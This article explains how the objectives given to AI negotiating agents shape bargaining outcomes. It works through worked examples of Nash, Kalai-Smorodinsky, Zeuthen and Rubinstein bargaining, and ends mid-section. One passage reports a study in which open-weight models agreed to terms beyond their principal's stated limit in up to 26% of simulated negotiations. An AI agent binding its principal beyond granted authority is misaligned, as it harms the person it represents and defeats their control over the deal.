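# How the objectives given to AI agents determine the terms of the deals they bargain

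## What an AI agent is given before it bargains

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software makes offers and decides which ones to accept on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. Some companies already use it. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, mention Walmart, which uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which agents running on its Claude models traded employees' belongings without human intervention.

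The words "principal" and "agent" come from law and economics. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, applies to AI agents the duties that a human negotiator owes under American agency law. Loyalty means never binding the principal to terms worse than the principal's limit. Obedience means taking binding steps only within the authority that the principal granted. The other duties are confidentiality, candour and diligence. An agent can hardly be loyal to wishes it has no record of, so somebody has to give it a specified objective. This is what a principal or developer has told or trained the agent to pursue, whether as a formula, a set of limits or instructions in words.

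Suppose a buyer and a seller each send an agent to settle the price of a service that is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 40 to provide. At a price p, the buyer gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 40. These gains always add up to 60, which is the surplus. Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both parties better off than no deal. At 70, they gain 30 each; at 90, the seller gains 50 and the buyer 10. The service's value to the buyer and cost to the seller show that a deal is worth making, but they don't determine the price within that range.

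### The parts of an objective

The 100 and the 40 are reservation prices, the worst price at which each party still prefers a deal to no deal. An objective can contain much more than a reservation price, and each part affects a different aspect of the deal.

| Part of the objective | Question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation price | Which prices are acceptable at all? | At most 100 for the buyer, at least 40 for the seller |
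| Disagreement payoff | What does a party have while, or if, there is no agreement? | 0 for both |
| Attitude to risk | How much would a party concede to avoid a chance of no deal? | A nervous buyer may prefer a certain 80 to a gamble on 50 |
| Discount factor | What does another round of talks cost? | At 0.9, a gain of 30 next round counts as 27 now |
| Weights on several issues | Which concession on one issue pays for which on another? | Delivery a week earlier is worth 6 to the buyer and costs the seller 2 |

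A reservation price usually follows from a disagreement payoff. If the buyer has a makeshift in-house substitute that yields a gain of 15, it would no longer accept a price of 90, which would leave it with a gain of only 10. The buyer's reservation price falls to 100 − 15 = 85, and the surplus shrinks from 60 to 45.

An outside option is what a party can obtain by leaving the negotiation for good, for example by hiring another supplier. Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, models talks that can end in an agreement at some date, end with one party opting out at some date, or go on forever. Each of these outcomes can have its own payoff. In her model, the result depends on how the agents rank agreements against opting out and on how they value delay. A party will leave rather than accept an agreement it likes less than opting out.

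Weights matter when the agents bargain over more than price. With the figures in the table, both sides gain if delivery moves a week earlier for an extra payment between 2 and 6. An agent given only a price limit cannot find this trade, or cannot determine whether it benefits its principal.

### Code, prompts and training

Research on negotiating software began decades before language models. At the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin used game theory to design negotiation rules for computers whose owners have different goals (*Rules of Encounter*, 1994). In *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints*, Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin (1995) also accounted for the time that bargaining takes. Later in the decade, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings wrote concession strategies as adjustable functions of the deadline and the other side's behaviour, and the Automated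 Negotiating Agents Competition then gave researchers a regular way to compare hand-coded strategies (Albayaydh and Zhao, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, 2026). Benchmarks for large language models, which bargain in ordinary prose, began to appear in 2023. The scale has since grown a great deal. Liang and Xu cite a recent international competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents.

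In older systems, a programmer wrote the objective as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, study agents that each have their own utility function, with no common measure of success for the whole system. They say computers fit game theory better than people do, because a program actually adopts its rules of behaviour before play starts. If the code rejects every offer above the limit of 100, the agent will always refuse 101.

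A language model usually receives its objective as a prompt, the text placed before the model when the talks begin. Albayaydh and Zhao's prompts gave each agent its private valuations and told it to keep them secret. Liang and Xu also wrote the payoff formula into the prompt, with both sides' discount factors, and instructed the agents to refuse any contract that would lose money. They describe the prompt as "the agent's mandate". But a prompt constrains an agent less reliably than code does. Liu ran 17 open-weight models (models anyone can download) through 1,435 simulated consumer negotiations, and they agreed to terms worse than the principal's stated limit in 1% to 26% of them, depending on the model. The 26% came from a very small model, and most of the others stayed at 5% or below. Liu did not test any frontier commercial models. Even the best of the 17 occasionally accepted such terms,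 which a one-line check in code would have prevented.

The last way to give an agent an objective is through training. A developer lets a model negotiate many times, scores each result, for instance by the profit earned, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score, or reward, is the objective. The finished model may contain no readable copy of it, only tendencies that scored well in training. Most language models have also been trained on human ratings of their answers, which can make them too agreeable. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that this may explain why some agents concede early, but they did not test it.

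An agent that bargains from a prompt is also affected by its training. Liang and Xu gave nine models the same prompts and had each model play both buyer and seller. The buyer's share of the profit averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The written objectives were the same, so something else caused the price differences, but the experiment does not show whether it was a training reward, the training data or another difference between the companies' models.

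### One mandate, written two ways

Suppose that the buyer in the example loses a tenth of the value of a deal with every round of delay. A programmer could write the mandate like this, for an agreement at price p in round t:

U(p, t) = 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ × (100 − p), and U = 0 if there is no agreement.

The same buyer might brief a language model in words:

> Buy the service as cheaply as you can. It is worth 100 to us, so never pay more than that. Every round of talks makes a deal worth a tenth less to us. If you can't agree on a price, we will do without.

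The written brief and the formula match on price, delay and the consequence of failure, but they differ on risk. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain deal at 80 and a gamble with even chances of a deal at 50 and no deal at all. The certain deal gives 20. The gamble gives 50 half the time, or 25 on average, so an agent that maximises the average of the formula takes the gamble. The written brief doesn't cover risk, so a cautious reader would take the certain deal, and a language model might choose either. Any utility function implies an attitude to risk, whether or not its writer intended one, and a straight-line formula like this one implies indifference.

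Instructions in words can also include details that a payoff formula leaves out. In one of Liu's scenarios, an agent negotiates a $5,450 hospital bill for a patient named Ethan. The agent may settle on its own for $2,650 or less. Between $2,650 and $3,600 it must ask Ethan first, and it may never agree to more than $3,600. It must also ask before sharing his pay stubs and must not mention his inheritance. If there is no deal, Ethan will request a billing audit and a payment plan for the full amount.

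Liu scores the agreement with the formula (v − r) / (v* − r), where v is the amount agreed, r is the reservation value of $3,600, and v* is the best amount an agent could reach while keeping to its duties. If that best amount were $2,000, a settlement at $2,800 would score (2,800 − 3,600) / (2,000 − 3,600) = 0.5, halfway between the reservation value and the best amount. Failing to reach an agreement scores 0, and so does a deal exactly at the reservation value. The formula leaves out the range in which the agent must ask, because that range affects who may decide, not how Ethan ranks the amounts. Liu checks it separately.

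Ethan's written mandate forbids settling for more than $3,600, which is a little odd, because a settlement at, say, $4,000 looks better than a payment plan for the full $5,450. The limit makes sense if he expects the audit to cut the bill substantially, which it might, since the itemised bill charges twice for a scan. The agent has no estimate of what the audit is worth, so it cannot work out the limit itself and has to take it as given.

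### Efficient deals

A deal is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no change to it would benefit one party without harming another. In the example, every price from 40 to 100 is efficient if the agents agree at once, because any change in price helps one agent and hurts the other. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't narrow the price within that range. Walking away is inefficient, and so is agreeing late when delay leaves the agents worse off.

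An agent's objective matters more when the deal covers several issues. Albayaydh and Zhao built a test in which two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first agent's prompt values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the second agent's prompt reverses these weights. Splitting both goods equally gives each agent 150 points, 300 in total. If the first agent takes all of A and the second all of B, each gets 200 points, 400 in total. The equal split looks fair but falls 100 points short of that total. When Albayaydh and Zhao let two of Meta's Llama models chat freely, their deals reached on average about 75% of the highest possible total, which is what an equal split yields. With a fixed format for offers, the averages rose to between 76% and 84%. The models are small by current standards, each condition had 30 trials, and an average near 75% does not prove that the agents split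 both goods equally.

Their measure is also stricter than efficiency in the sense used here. If the first agent gets all of A and half of B, it has 250 points and the second agent has 100, for a total of only 350. The deal is still efficient, because neither agent can gain from further exchange unless the other loses. Zlotkin and Rosenschein put Pareto efficiency ahead of the highest total for this kind of case, because an agent that serves one principal has no reason to accept less so that the total can rise.

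### Rules of the game, and a game solved backward

An agent's objective ranks outcomes, while the protocol sets who may propose what, when, and how the talks end. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the protocol to the rules for moving the pieces in chess, and an agent's strategy to a player's way of choosing the next move. Albayaydh and Zhao write a protocol for Agent2Agent, a Google standard for exchanging messages between agents. Their protocol allows an offer, an acceptance, or a rejection that ends the talks. It also numbers the turns and fixes the last one in advance, but it doesn't specify what any outcome is worth to anyone. When the agent is a language model, the objective and the protocol are easy to confuse because they often arrive in one prompt. Ethan's agent, for example, receives his limits, a list of permitted actions and a maximum of ten turns as a single text.

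Objectives and protocol together can determine a price. For example, two agents with a discount factor of 0.9 might bargain for at most two rounds over the earlier service, which is worth 100 and costs 40. The buyer's agent proposes a price first. If the seller's agent refuses, it proposes a price in round two. If the buyer's agent refuses that price, the talks end and both gain nothing. This example assumes that each agent knows the other's objective and accepts when it is indifferent.

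We can solve this by backward induction, which means starting from the last round. In round two, the buyer's agent can only accept the seller's price or get nothing, so it accepts any price up to 100. The seller's agent therefore asks for 100 and gains the full 60. Discounted to round one, that gain equals 0.9 × 60 = 54, so in round one the seller's agent accepts any price that yields at least 54, which means 94 or more. The buyer's agent offers 94 and the two agree immediately, with a gain of 6 for the buyer and 54 for the seller.

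These plans form a subgame perfect equilibrium: every party's plan is optimal from every point of the game onward, including points that the game never reaches. This condition rules out empty threats. Suppose the seller's agent announces that it will refuse any first offer below 99. If the buyer's agent believes this, its best reply is to offer 99. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own plan, so the plans form a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker and more familiar notion. But if the buyer's agent did offer 95, the seller's agent would gain 55 by accepting, while refusing would lead to a gain worth only 54. Carrying out the threat would go against the seller's agent's own objective, so its plan is not subgame perfect. Kraus uses subgame perfect equilibrium for this reason. She also warns that such formal theory assumes strict negotiation rules and rational agents with plenty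 of computing power, and that the solution needs amending when the agents do not know each other's preferences.

If the protocol changes so that the seller's agent proposes first and the buyer's agent second, the price falls from 94 to 46, even though both objectives stay the same. In round two the buyer's agent would offer 40 and gain 60, which is worth 54 in round one, so the seller's agent has to open at 46.

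## Walk-away payoffs and attitudes to risk

In the two-round game, the price was 94 or 46 depending on which agent proposed first. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) left out the protocol and asked what two parties should expect to gain, given only their preferences over the possible deals and over having no deal. Most economists had thought the outcome also depended on a vague "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*.

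Nash assumed that bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Each has a utility function that covers gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes, and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. The theory does not cover an agent that can rank deals but has no such utility function.

### Four axioms and a product

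Nash's solution follows from four conditions, or axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires of the agents | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | They never settle on a deal if another one would give both of them more | They agree at once, at a price from 40 to 100 |
| Symmetry | If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally | Each could gain up to 60 and has 0 without a deal, so each gains 30 |
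| Scale invariance | They reach the same deal whatever units each utility function uses | Counting the seller's gain in cents changes nothing |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If other deals become unavailable, they keep the one they would have chosen | If a law bans prices above 80, they still settle at 70 |

Nash himself listed three assumptions about the solution. Scale invariance came from his definition of utility, which leaves the unit and the zero point open. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out all four and proves that only one rule satisfies them. The agents choose the deal that maximises

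(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u is an agent's utility from the deal and d is its disagreement payoff. In the running example the product is (100 − p)(p − 40). A price of 60 gives 40 × 20 = 800 and a price of 90 gives 10 × 50 = 500. The maximum is 30 × 30 = 900, at a price of 70.

Efficiency and symmetry are enough to get 70 here because the two positions mirror each other. The other two axioms are needed when the positions are not symmetric. Nash's proof takes the deal with the largest product and rescales both utility functions so that each agent gets exactly 1 from it. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and the original deal would have a product above 1, and Nash counts lotteries as available deals. The proof then adds imaginary deals, whose utilities also add up to no more than 2, until the whole set is symmetric. Efficiency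 and symmetry imply that the agents would choose 1 each from this larger set. Independence implies that they still choose it once the imaginary deals are removed.

The same formula applies to bargaining over several issues. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack. He receives a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 20 to him and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill trades the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

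Nash's solution doesn't specify a bargaining protocol, but software has to follow one. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected the solution to specific protocols. They studied games in which the parties take turns to propose and want to settle either because delay makes a deal worth less to them or because the talks might break down. As that pressure becomes negligible, the outcome of each game approaches Nash's solution, or a weighted version of it if one side is more patient. The connection holds only if the modeller uses the right value for d.

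### A payoff while waiting and a payoff for leaving

Suppose the seller's equipment can earn money on short jobs until a contract starts. If no contract ever comes, this income is worth 20, which is the seller's disagreement payoff. The product becomes (100 − p)(p − 60), which is largest at a price of 80, where the seller gains 40 and the buyer 20. Each party receives its disagreement payoff plus half of the remaining 40.

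Now suppose there are no short jobs, but another customer will pay 60 for the same service. Selling to that customer also yields 20, but the seller has to end the talks to get it. This is an outside option, and it leaves the price at 70. The seller already expects a gain of 30, so it would lose by leaving for 20, and the buyer's agent can ignore any threat to do so. The short jobs work differently because they pay the seller while it waits, with no need for a threat. The seller therefore loses less by holding out than it did before, while the buyer loses just as much.

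An outside option matters only when it is better than the deal the agent would otherwise get. If the other customer offers 80, the seller's agent gains 40 by leaving. The buyer's agent then has to match the offer, so the price rises to 80 but no further.

| What the seller's alternative yields | Price if it is a disagreement payoff | Price if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
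| 20 | 80 | 70 |
| 30 | 85 | 70 |
| 40 | 90 | 80 |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, complained that economists had often "naively treated" outside options as disagreement payoffs. Their experiment compared this conventional approach with the prediction that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise leave to take it, and that prediction performed well against the conventional one. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* argues that legal scholars have made the same mistake, and that most legal bargaining involves outside options.

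A principal briefing an agent can easily confuse an outside option with income earned during the talks. The seller's reservation price is 60 in both versions of the example, so a principal might simply write "never accept less than 60". That limit is correct, but the agent can't tell from it whether to expect 70 or 80. An agent that splits the difference between the two reservation prices would hold out for 80. If the 20 is really an outside option, which the seller gets only by leaving the talks, the buyer's agent has no reason to go above 70, and the talks may stall even though both principals want a deal. Conversely, a seller's agent that treats income from short jobs during the talks as an outside option gives away 10. The principal therefore has to specify when the money arrives and whether the seller must leave to get it.

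Talks can also end without anyone choosing to leave, for example if the buyer's firm freezes its budget. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give a formula for this case. If talks break down at rate λ and the agents discount the future at rate ρ, a payoff of b after a breakdown counts as λb / (λ + ρ) in Nash's product. Suppose that both rates are 1% a day and that the seller would get 20 after a breakdown. The 20 then counts as 10, and the price is 75. The price approaches 80 as the ratio λ/ρ grows, and 70 as the ratio falls towards zero.

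The result for outside options also depends on the protocol. It assumes, as in face-to-face bargaining, that an agent can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a variant, suited to quick deals by telephone, in which an agent can leave right after the other side refuses its offer, and so can present that offer as final. The other side believes this threat in only some of the equilibria, so the objectives no longer determine a single price. Software agents exchange messages in fractions of a second, so the telephone version is at least as relevant to them as the face-to-face one.

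### What caution costs

Suppose disagreement payoffs are again zero and the seller's utility still equals its gain, but the buyer's utility is the square root of its gain. A gain of 25 then gives the buyer a utility of 5, and a gain of 100 gives it a utility of 10. This buyer is risk-averse. It prefers a certain gain of 30 to an even chance of 60 or nothing, because √30 is about 5.5 and half of √60 is about 3.9.

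If the buyer gains g, the seller gains 60 − g, and the agents maximise √g × (60 − g). Squaring this expression does not change where its maximum is, so we can maximise g(60 − g)² instead. The derivative is (60 − g)(60 − 3g), and the maximum is at g = 20. The buyer's gain falls from 30 to 20, and the price rises from 70 to 80.

The buyer does worse because it is less willing to risk the deal for better terms. At a price of 70, the seller would accept up to a 3.2% risk (1 − 30/31) of ending the talks to try for one more unit, while the cautious buyer would accept only 1.6% (1 − √(30/31)). At a price of 80, both would accept about 2.4%.

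Kıbrıs gets the same proportions in an example where a country that wants to join the European Union bargains with it over the country's tariff on EU imports. The tariff can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the country's utility changes from linear to a square root. If the EU's utility is also a square root, the tariff returns to 1/2, so the outcome depends on which side is more risk-averse. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler showed in 1981 that, in general, an agent does better under Nash's solution when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. A principal may therefore want its agent to appear less risk-averse than the principal is.

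A programmer can make an agent cautious by accident. Taking the square root of savings is a natural way to express that the first 10 units matter more to a small firm than the last 10, but it also makes the agent concede 10 units more than an agent with a linear formula would.

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, question why attitudes to risk should affect the final deal, which is a fixed price and contains no risk. One explanation is that the talks might fail because neither side can be sure what the other will do, but Nash's model contains no such probabilities. Volij and Winter replace expected utility with a theory in which risk aversion changes how an agent weighs probabilities, while each extra unit of money is worth the same. With two risk-averse agents, a change in risk aversion then has no effect on Nash's division. So the move from 70 to 80 depends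 on using a single curve for both the value of money and the attitude to risk. An agent coded to maximise expected utility has such a curve by construction, but the same cannot be assumed of a language model whose prompt only says "be careful".

Caution can also improve an agent's terms, when the deal itself is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that may leave a party worse off than no agreement would have. Suppose the service works only half the time. It is worth 200 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it fails, and the buyer pays a fixed price in advance. The average value is still 100, so two risk-neutral agents still settle at 70. Now let the buyer count each unit of loss one and a half times as heavily as a unit of gain. Its expected utility at price p is

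½(200 − p) − ½ × 1.5p = 100 − 1.25p.

This reaches zero at 80, so 80 is the buyer's new reservation price. The product (100 − 1.25p)(p − 40) is largest at p = 60. The cautious buyer pays 10 less than a risk-neutral one because the seller has to compensate it for the risk of paying for nothing. That risk comes from agreeing, whereas the square-root buyer's risk was failing to agree, which made it eager to settle.

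Caution also need not lead to weak terms when the parties do not know each other's preferences. The economist Martin Osborne analysed a model of this situation and found that an increase in one party's risk aversion can hurt its opponent. A party may even want to seem more cautious than it is.

### Doubling the numbers, and rules that disagree

If a programmer doubles every number in the buyer's utility function, Nash's product doubles for every deal, and the deal with the largest product stays the same. This is reasonable, since the doubled function ranks all deals and gambles as before. It also helps when different companies write the two agents, because one agent may score deals in dollars and the other on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody has to convert between them.

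Scale invariance also has a less appealing consequence, which Volij and Winter illustrate with poker chips. Two agents divide 50 chips, each worth one cent to whoever gets it. Then the second agent's chips become worth two cents each. If utility is linear in money, this doubles the second agent's utilities, so a scale-invariant rule divides the chips as before. But the amount of money at stake has changed, not just the units of utility. Someone might well think the first agent should get more chips in compensation, and no scale-invariant rule allows that.

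Three well-known rules are alternatives to Nash's. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives one of them from a different set of four axioms. This rule gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal acceptable to the other. The egalitarian rule gives both agents the same utility gain, and the utilitarian rule maximises the sum of their utilities. In the running example, when both utility functions are straight lines, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules also lead to a price of 70. The utilitarian rule doesn't determine a price, because the gains add up to 60 whatever the price is.

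With the square-root buyer and the linear seller, all four rules disagree.

| Rule | Price | Price after doubling the buyer's utility numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 80 | 80 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| Egalitarian | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| Utilitarian | 99.75 | 99 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky price solves √(g/60) = (60 − g)/60, which gives the buyer a gain of about 22.9. Caution costs the buyer about 7 here, compared with 10 under Nash's rule. The egalitarian price solves √g = 60 − g. It is low because the buyer's utility is only the square root of its gain, so the buyer needs a gain of almost 53 to reach the utility of 7.3 that the seller gets from a gain of 7.3. Under the utilitarian rule, the seller gets nearly everything, because once the buyer's gain exceeds 0.25, an extra unit of money adds more to the seller's utility than to the buyer's.

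The last two prices depend on an arbitrary choice of units for the buyer's utility function. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules make sense only if one point of utility means the same for both principals. That may be true inside one company whose agents all report profit in dollars. Agents that represent strangers, such as those of Zlotkin and Rosenschein, have no such common measure. The utilitarian rule also ignores disagreement payoffs, so unless a designer adds a restriction, it can select a deal that leaves one agent worse off than walking away.

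### The dispute over independence

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to the independence axiom. Suppose that a regulator caps the price at 70. Nash's solution was already 70, so the cap doesn't change it. But the cap lowers the seller's maximum gain from 60 to 30, while the buyer's stays at 60. This plausibly weakens the seller's position, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule reflects that by giving each agent two thirds of its maximum gain, which is 40 for the buyer and 20 for the seller, at a price of 60.

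Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence axiom with a monotonicity axiom. When new deals become available and the other agent's maximum payoff stays the same, an agent must not end up worse off. Nash's rule violates this axiom. Suppose two agents can choose between payoffs of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), or any lottery among them. Nash's rule selects (75, 75), which has the highest product, 5,625. If a new deal worth (100, 70) becomes available, Nash's rule switches to it because its product is 7,000. The second agent's payoff falls from 75 to 70 even though its options have improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would instead use a lottery between (100, 70) and (0, 100) that gives each agent about 77.

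Nash defended independence by arguing that if two rational parties consider a deal fair when they can choose from a large set, they should be willing to agree in advance to rule out some of the deals they wouldn't choose. That would put them in the same position as parties who only ever had the smaller set. The argument is convincing if the parties judge a deal against the alternatives they could realistically move to, but less so if the most they could have hoped for affects what they think they deserve, an effect that Kalai and Smorodinsky build into their rule.

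A stronger reply comes from models of the bargaining process. In the game with alternating offers and a small risk of breakdown, each agent compares the current offer with what it would get by refusing and proposing something slightly better. When rounds are short, the agents compare only prices close to 70, so a price of 95, which neither agent expects at any stage, doesn't affect the deal. Kıbrıs also reports a game by van Damme in which the agents announce bargaining rules instead of prices, and conflicting announcements shrink the set of available deals. For a large class of rules, both agents announce Nash's rule in the only equilibrium.

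Moulin designed a game that produces the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, in which the players first bid for the right to propose. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that such an auction counts as bargaining in the usual sense, so Nash's solution has better support as a prediction for agents that trade offers. An online marketplace that imposes a settlement on two agents, however, acts as an arbitrator, and it may have good reason to promise users that they will never lose out because their options improved.

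### Zeuthen's rule

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described a way to reach an agreement through small concessions in 1930, two decades before Nash's paper. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, linked it to Nash's solution, and designers of negotiating software later adopted it because it is easy to program. In each round, both agents have a proposal on the table, and the program works as follows:

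1. For each agent, calculate the utility it would lose by accepting the other's proposal. Divide this by the utility it would lose if the talks failed, counting from its own proposal. The result is the highest risk of failure that the agent would accept to insist on its own terms.
2. The agent with the lower number concedes.
3. It concedes just enough that the other agent has the lower number in the next round.
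4. Repeat until one agent's proposal is acceptable to the other.

In the running example with linear utilities, disagreement payoffs of zero and whole-number prices, the buyer's agent opens at 50, which would give the buyer 50 and the seller 10. The seller's agent opens at 95, which would give the buyer 5 and the seller 55.

| | Buyer's proposal | Seller's proposal | Buyer's risk limit | Seller's risk limit | Who concedes |
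|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50 | 95 | (50 − 5)/50 = 0.90 | (55 − 10)/55 = 0.82 | Seller, to 89 |
| Round 2 | 50 | 89 | (50 − 11)/50 = 0.78 | (49 − 10)/49 = 0.80 | Buyer, to 52 |

In round 1, the seller's agent comes down to 89 because 90 would only have made the two limits equal. In round 2, the buyer's agent goes up to 52 because 51 would also have made them equal. The concessions continue in small steps until the buyer's agent offers 70 and the seller's agent accepts.

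The comparison in step 2 is algebraically equivalent to comparing the proposals' Nash products, and the agent whose own proposal has the smaller product concedes. In round 1, the buyer's proposal has a product of 50 × 10 = 500 and the seller's has 5 × 55 = 275, so the seller's agent has to concede. Each concession produces a proposal with a larger product than any before it, and the process stops when no larger product exists, at 30 × 30 = 900. If the buyer has the square-root objective instead, the same opening proposals give the buyer's agent a limit of only 1 − √(5/50) = 0.68 in round 1, so it has to concede first.

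The procedure requires each agent to know the other's utility function and disagreement payoff. Agents prompted to keep their valuations secret, as Albayaydh and Zhao's were, could not run it unmodified.

Self-interest alone does not justify the rule either. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein study a simplified version in which two agents with incompatible demands simultaneously decide whether to concede or hold out. This game has three Nash equilibria, and Harsanyi needed extra principles of rationality, which they call "semi-cooperative", to select the one that Zeuthen's rule prescribes. Suppose someone programs the seller's agent to stay at 80 forever. A buyer's agent that follows the rule will raise its offer to 61, where the product is 39 × 21 = 819 and exceeds the 800 of the seller's proposal, and then wait for the seller's agent to concede. Both principals end up with nothing, although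 the buyer would have gained 20 by accepting 80.

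## Time preferences and the alternating-offers model

Nash's formula does not take time into account. Time did matter in the two-round game, but the price there depended mostly on who could make the last offer, and many negotiations have no last offer that both sides know in advance. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models bargaining without a fixed last offer. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts the other's proposal. Each refusal uses up time. Players don't have to stand by their earlier offers, and if they never agree, both get nothing.

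Delay is the only thing that pressures the parties to settle in this alternating-offers model. The economist John Cross pointed out in 1969 that parties who don't care when they agree have no reason to care whether they agree. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein cite his remark to explain why patience might determine how much each party gets.

### The first proposer's share

The game has no last round, so we can't solve it by backward induction. But if the buyer's agent proposes today and two refusals follow, it will be in the same position two rounds later. So we can look for a pair of offers, one from each agent, that they would make every time they propose.

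Agent 1 proposes first, and the agents' discount factors are δ₁ and δ₂. Let x be the share of the surplus that agent 1 keeps whenever it proposes, and y the share that agent 2 keeps whenever it proposes.

1. If agent 2 refuses an offer, it proposes in the next round and keeps y. That is worth δ₂y now, so agent 2 accepts any offer of at least δ₂y.
2. Agent 1 has no reason to offer more than that, so x = 1 − δ₂y.
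3. With the roles reversed, y = 1 − δ₁x.
4. Substituting step 3 into step 2 gives x = 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁x), and therefore

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

In the running example the surplus is 60. If both discount factors are 0.9 and the buyer's agent proposes first, its share is 0.1/0.19, or about 52.6%. The price is 68.42, so the buyer's agent gains 31.58 and the seller's agent gains 28.42. If the seller's agent refused, it could propose 71.58 in the next round and gain 31.58, but that is worth only 0.9 × 31.58 = 28.42 now, so it accepts.

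| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Price if the buyer's agent proposes first | Price if the seller's agent proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 68.42 | 71.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 43.75 | 49.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 90.63 | 96.25 |

When the seller's discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the price falls by more than 20, whichever agent proposes first. The more patient agent then gets 94% of the surplus if it proposes first and 84% if it doesn't. Proposing first improves an agent's price by about 3 when both agents are patient and by almost 6 when one is impatient, because a responder concedes more to avoid another round when delay reduces its payoff more.

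The agents in this equilibrium settle in round one, and the discount factors affect the price only through what each agent would lose by waiting. Both agents therefore have to know both discount factors, as Liang and Xu's agents did.

### Why there is no other equilibrium

The four steps show that one pair of plans is an equilibrium, but they don't rule out other equilibria, in which the agents' plans might depend on the history of the talks. For example, the seller's agent might respond to a low offer by insisting on a much higher price from then on, and the buyer's agent might offer 90 at once to avoid this.

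Rubinstein proved that no such plans can form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Shaked and Sutton (1984) gave a shorter proof in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, an article about a firm that bargains with its workers and can, with some friction, replace them with unemployed outsiders. The proof bounds what each agent could gain in any equilibrium, then tightens those bounds.

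Suppose again that both discount factors are 0.9. When the seller's agent proposes, it can gain at most the whole surplus of 60. Refusing an offer is therefore worth at most 0.9 × 60 = 54 to it, so it accepts anything above 54. This means the buyer's agent can gain at least 6 when it proposes. If it refuses an offer from the seller's agent, it can gain that 6 a round later, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 now. The seller's agent can therefore gain at most 60 − 5.4 = 54.6 when it proposes, and we can repeat the argument with 54.6 in place of 60.

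| Pass | Most the seller's agent can gain as proposer | Least the buyer's agent can gain as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 54.60 | 10.86 |
| 3 | 50.23 | 14.80 |
| 4 | 46.68 | 17.99 |
| Limit | 31.58 | 31.58 |

Swapping the two agents gives a ceiling for the buyer's agent and a floor for the seller's agent, and these also converge to 31.58. The buyer's agent therefore gains exactly 31.58 when it proposes, whatever plans the two agents use.

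The general argument uses two inequalities. Let m be the smallest share that agent 1 gets as proposer in any equilibrium, and M the largest share that agent 2 gets as proposer. Agent 2 accepts anything above δ₂M, so m ≥ 1 − δ₂M. Agent 1 can refuse an offer and get at least m a round later, which is worth δ₁m now, so M ≤ 1 − δ₁m. Together these imply m ≥ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). Repeating the argument with the agents swapped shows that agent 1 can get at most this share as proposer, so agent 1 gets exactly this share in every equilibrium in which it proposes first.

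A modeller could reach the same answer more quickly by assuming that agents ignore the past. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein consider that assumption hard to justify. It would require an agent to keep expecting an even split from an opponent that was supposed to offer one but has demanded 60% in every round so far. Shaked and Sutton's proof doesn't need the assumption, so the result is more useful for predicting what adaptive software will do.

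The argument for a single equilibrium requires two agents whose rankings of future deals don't change as time passes. *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2017) shows that the argument fails without this consistency, although the most commonly studied inconsistency, a bias towards the present, still leaves a single equilibrium under standard assumptions.

### When offers come faster

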